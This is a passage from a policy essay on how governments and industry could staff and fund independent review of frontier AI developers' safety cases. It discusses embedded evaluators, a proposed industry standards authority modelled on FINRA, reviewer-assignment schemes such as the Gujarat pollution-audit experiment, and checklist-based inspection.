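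Licensing auditors reduces the government's workload because officials can examine a few auditors thoroughly and then check only some of their reviews. But it doesn't create more experts. Lawfare notes that independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models are even fewer than the officials overseeing those models in Brussels. Officials would also need considerable expertise to tell a good auditor from a lenient one.

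In November 2026 Australia's government announced plans for a public regulator that would enforce duties on frontier developers, including a duty to allow independent evaluation. The country's AI Safety Institute would supply the technical expertise (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). This division seems sensible, because the institute's researchers could concentrate on models while lawyers dealt with penalties. The government has not yet said which companies the law would cover or when it would take effect.

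### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", and OpenAI pledged to match it, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

This would solve much of the timing problem. An evaluator who has watched a model's training for months already knows the system when the safety case arrives, and can raise doubts while the developer still has time to make changes. She can also compare the safety case with what the developer's staff do.

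But the evaluators work inside the companies by invitation. The Associated Press notes that the companies can limit their access and do without their evaluations. Evaluators who work alongside the engineers may also come to see problems the way the engineers do.

A law could address the first problem by specifying what evaluators may see and requiring the regulator's consent before a developer removes an evaluator. Rotating evaluators between developers would help with the second, but developers would worry about their secrets, and each new evaluator would need months to learn the system.

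### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could start work by early 2027. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Hassabis's proposal, which is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded private organisation that regulates American brokers under government supervision.

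Hassabis wanted the US government to back the new body, and he wanted independent experts to hold most of its board seats. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

The current plan is weaker. The White House had considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. The planned authority would set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, support testing before release and accredit auditors. The planners have not decided whether it should test models itself.

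ETV Bharat reports that the authority would operate independently of government control, which would remove much of what makes FINRA effective. An American broker that deals with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, which can fine it or expel it from the business. A developer that disliked the new authority's verdict could presumably leave. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, said of such schemes that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard".

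Others fear that the authority would have too much power over the founders' competitors. It would decide which models count as frontier models, and some people in the industry think this could shut out developers of open models, which anyone can download. The companies have also asked for an exemption from competition law so they can coordinate on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests and warned of "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

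Both objections could be right, because the authority could be too weak to stop its founders and still burden everyone else. It could nonetheless help with safety cases by publishing what a good one contains and accrediting reviewers. That would start to establish the recognised good practice that frontier AI lacks. However, the authority might draw on people the government needs. Its possible scientific advisers reportedly include the head of METR and Paul Christiano, who leads AI safety at the American centre.

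### When the reviewed company pays

Developers could easily afford to pay for their own regulation. The $100 million a year that Obernolte thinks the American centre needs is 0.5% of the annual revenue of a company that takes in $20 billion. A charge in proportion to revenue would also be easier on smaller developers than a fixed fee for each safety case, which would take a larger share of their revenue.

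ONR's experience suggests that a company's influence over a reviewer it pays, the usual objection to such funding, depends on whether the company can also choose the reviewer. A nuclear operator pays for ONR's work but cannot switch to another regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that issued mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities and chose which agency to use, so an agency that gave harsh ratings could lose business.

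An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the same conclusion. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid these auditors a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. The researchers reported in 2013 that these auditors gave far more truthful reports and that the factories they visited polluted less.

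A regulator of frontier AI could copy most of this. Developers would pay into a common fund, the regulator would assign the reviewers, and a second team would repeat a random sample of the reviews. Repeating a review would reveal less than repeating a pollution reading, because two honest reviewers can disagree about an argument. But if one reviewer accepted far more safety cases than others who read the same cases, the regulator would know whose reviews to examine.

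### What a checklist would need

A checklist would take far less time to apply. At the invented figure of 30 releases a year, one inspector spending a week on each could almost handle them all, while the safety cases would need 36 reviewers. A state office could start by checking that every required document had arrived and was complete. However, the Building Safety Regulator's queue shows that checking plans against regulations can also take months when it requires specialists.

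Specialists would still have to write the list and keep it up to date. If they revised it once a year, about seven different models would have led Epoch's index between versions (52 / 7 ≈ 7.4). A few experts working on it continuously could keep it more current, and a single team could serve every developer, which makes good use of scarce experts. But someone would have to decide quickly whether each new incident required a new item, and the law would have to let the regulator add it without waiting for the legislature.

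Regulators and developers would still fight over access under a checklist. An inspector would have to stage a drill on the company's own systems to confirm that a monitor works, and she would need the model to run a prescribed test. She would usually not need the developer's research plans or the reasoning behind its choices, so the company would have less to keep secret. It would also matter less who employed her, because another inspector could repeat the drill. But she would need a legal right to enter the building while the model was in training, and the offices that now receive developers' reports lack that right.
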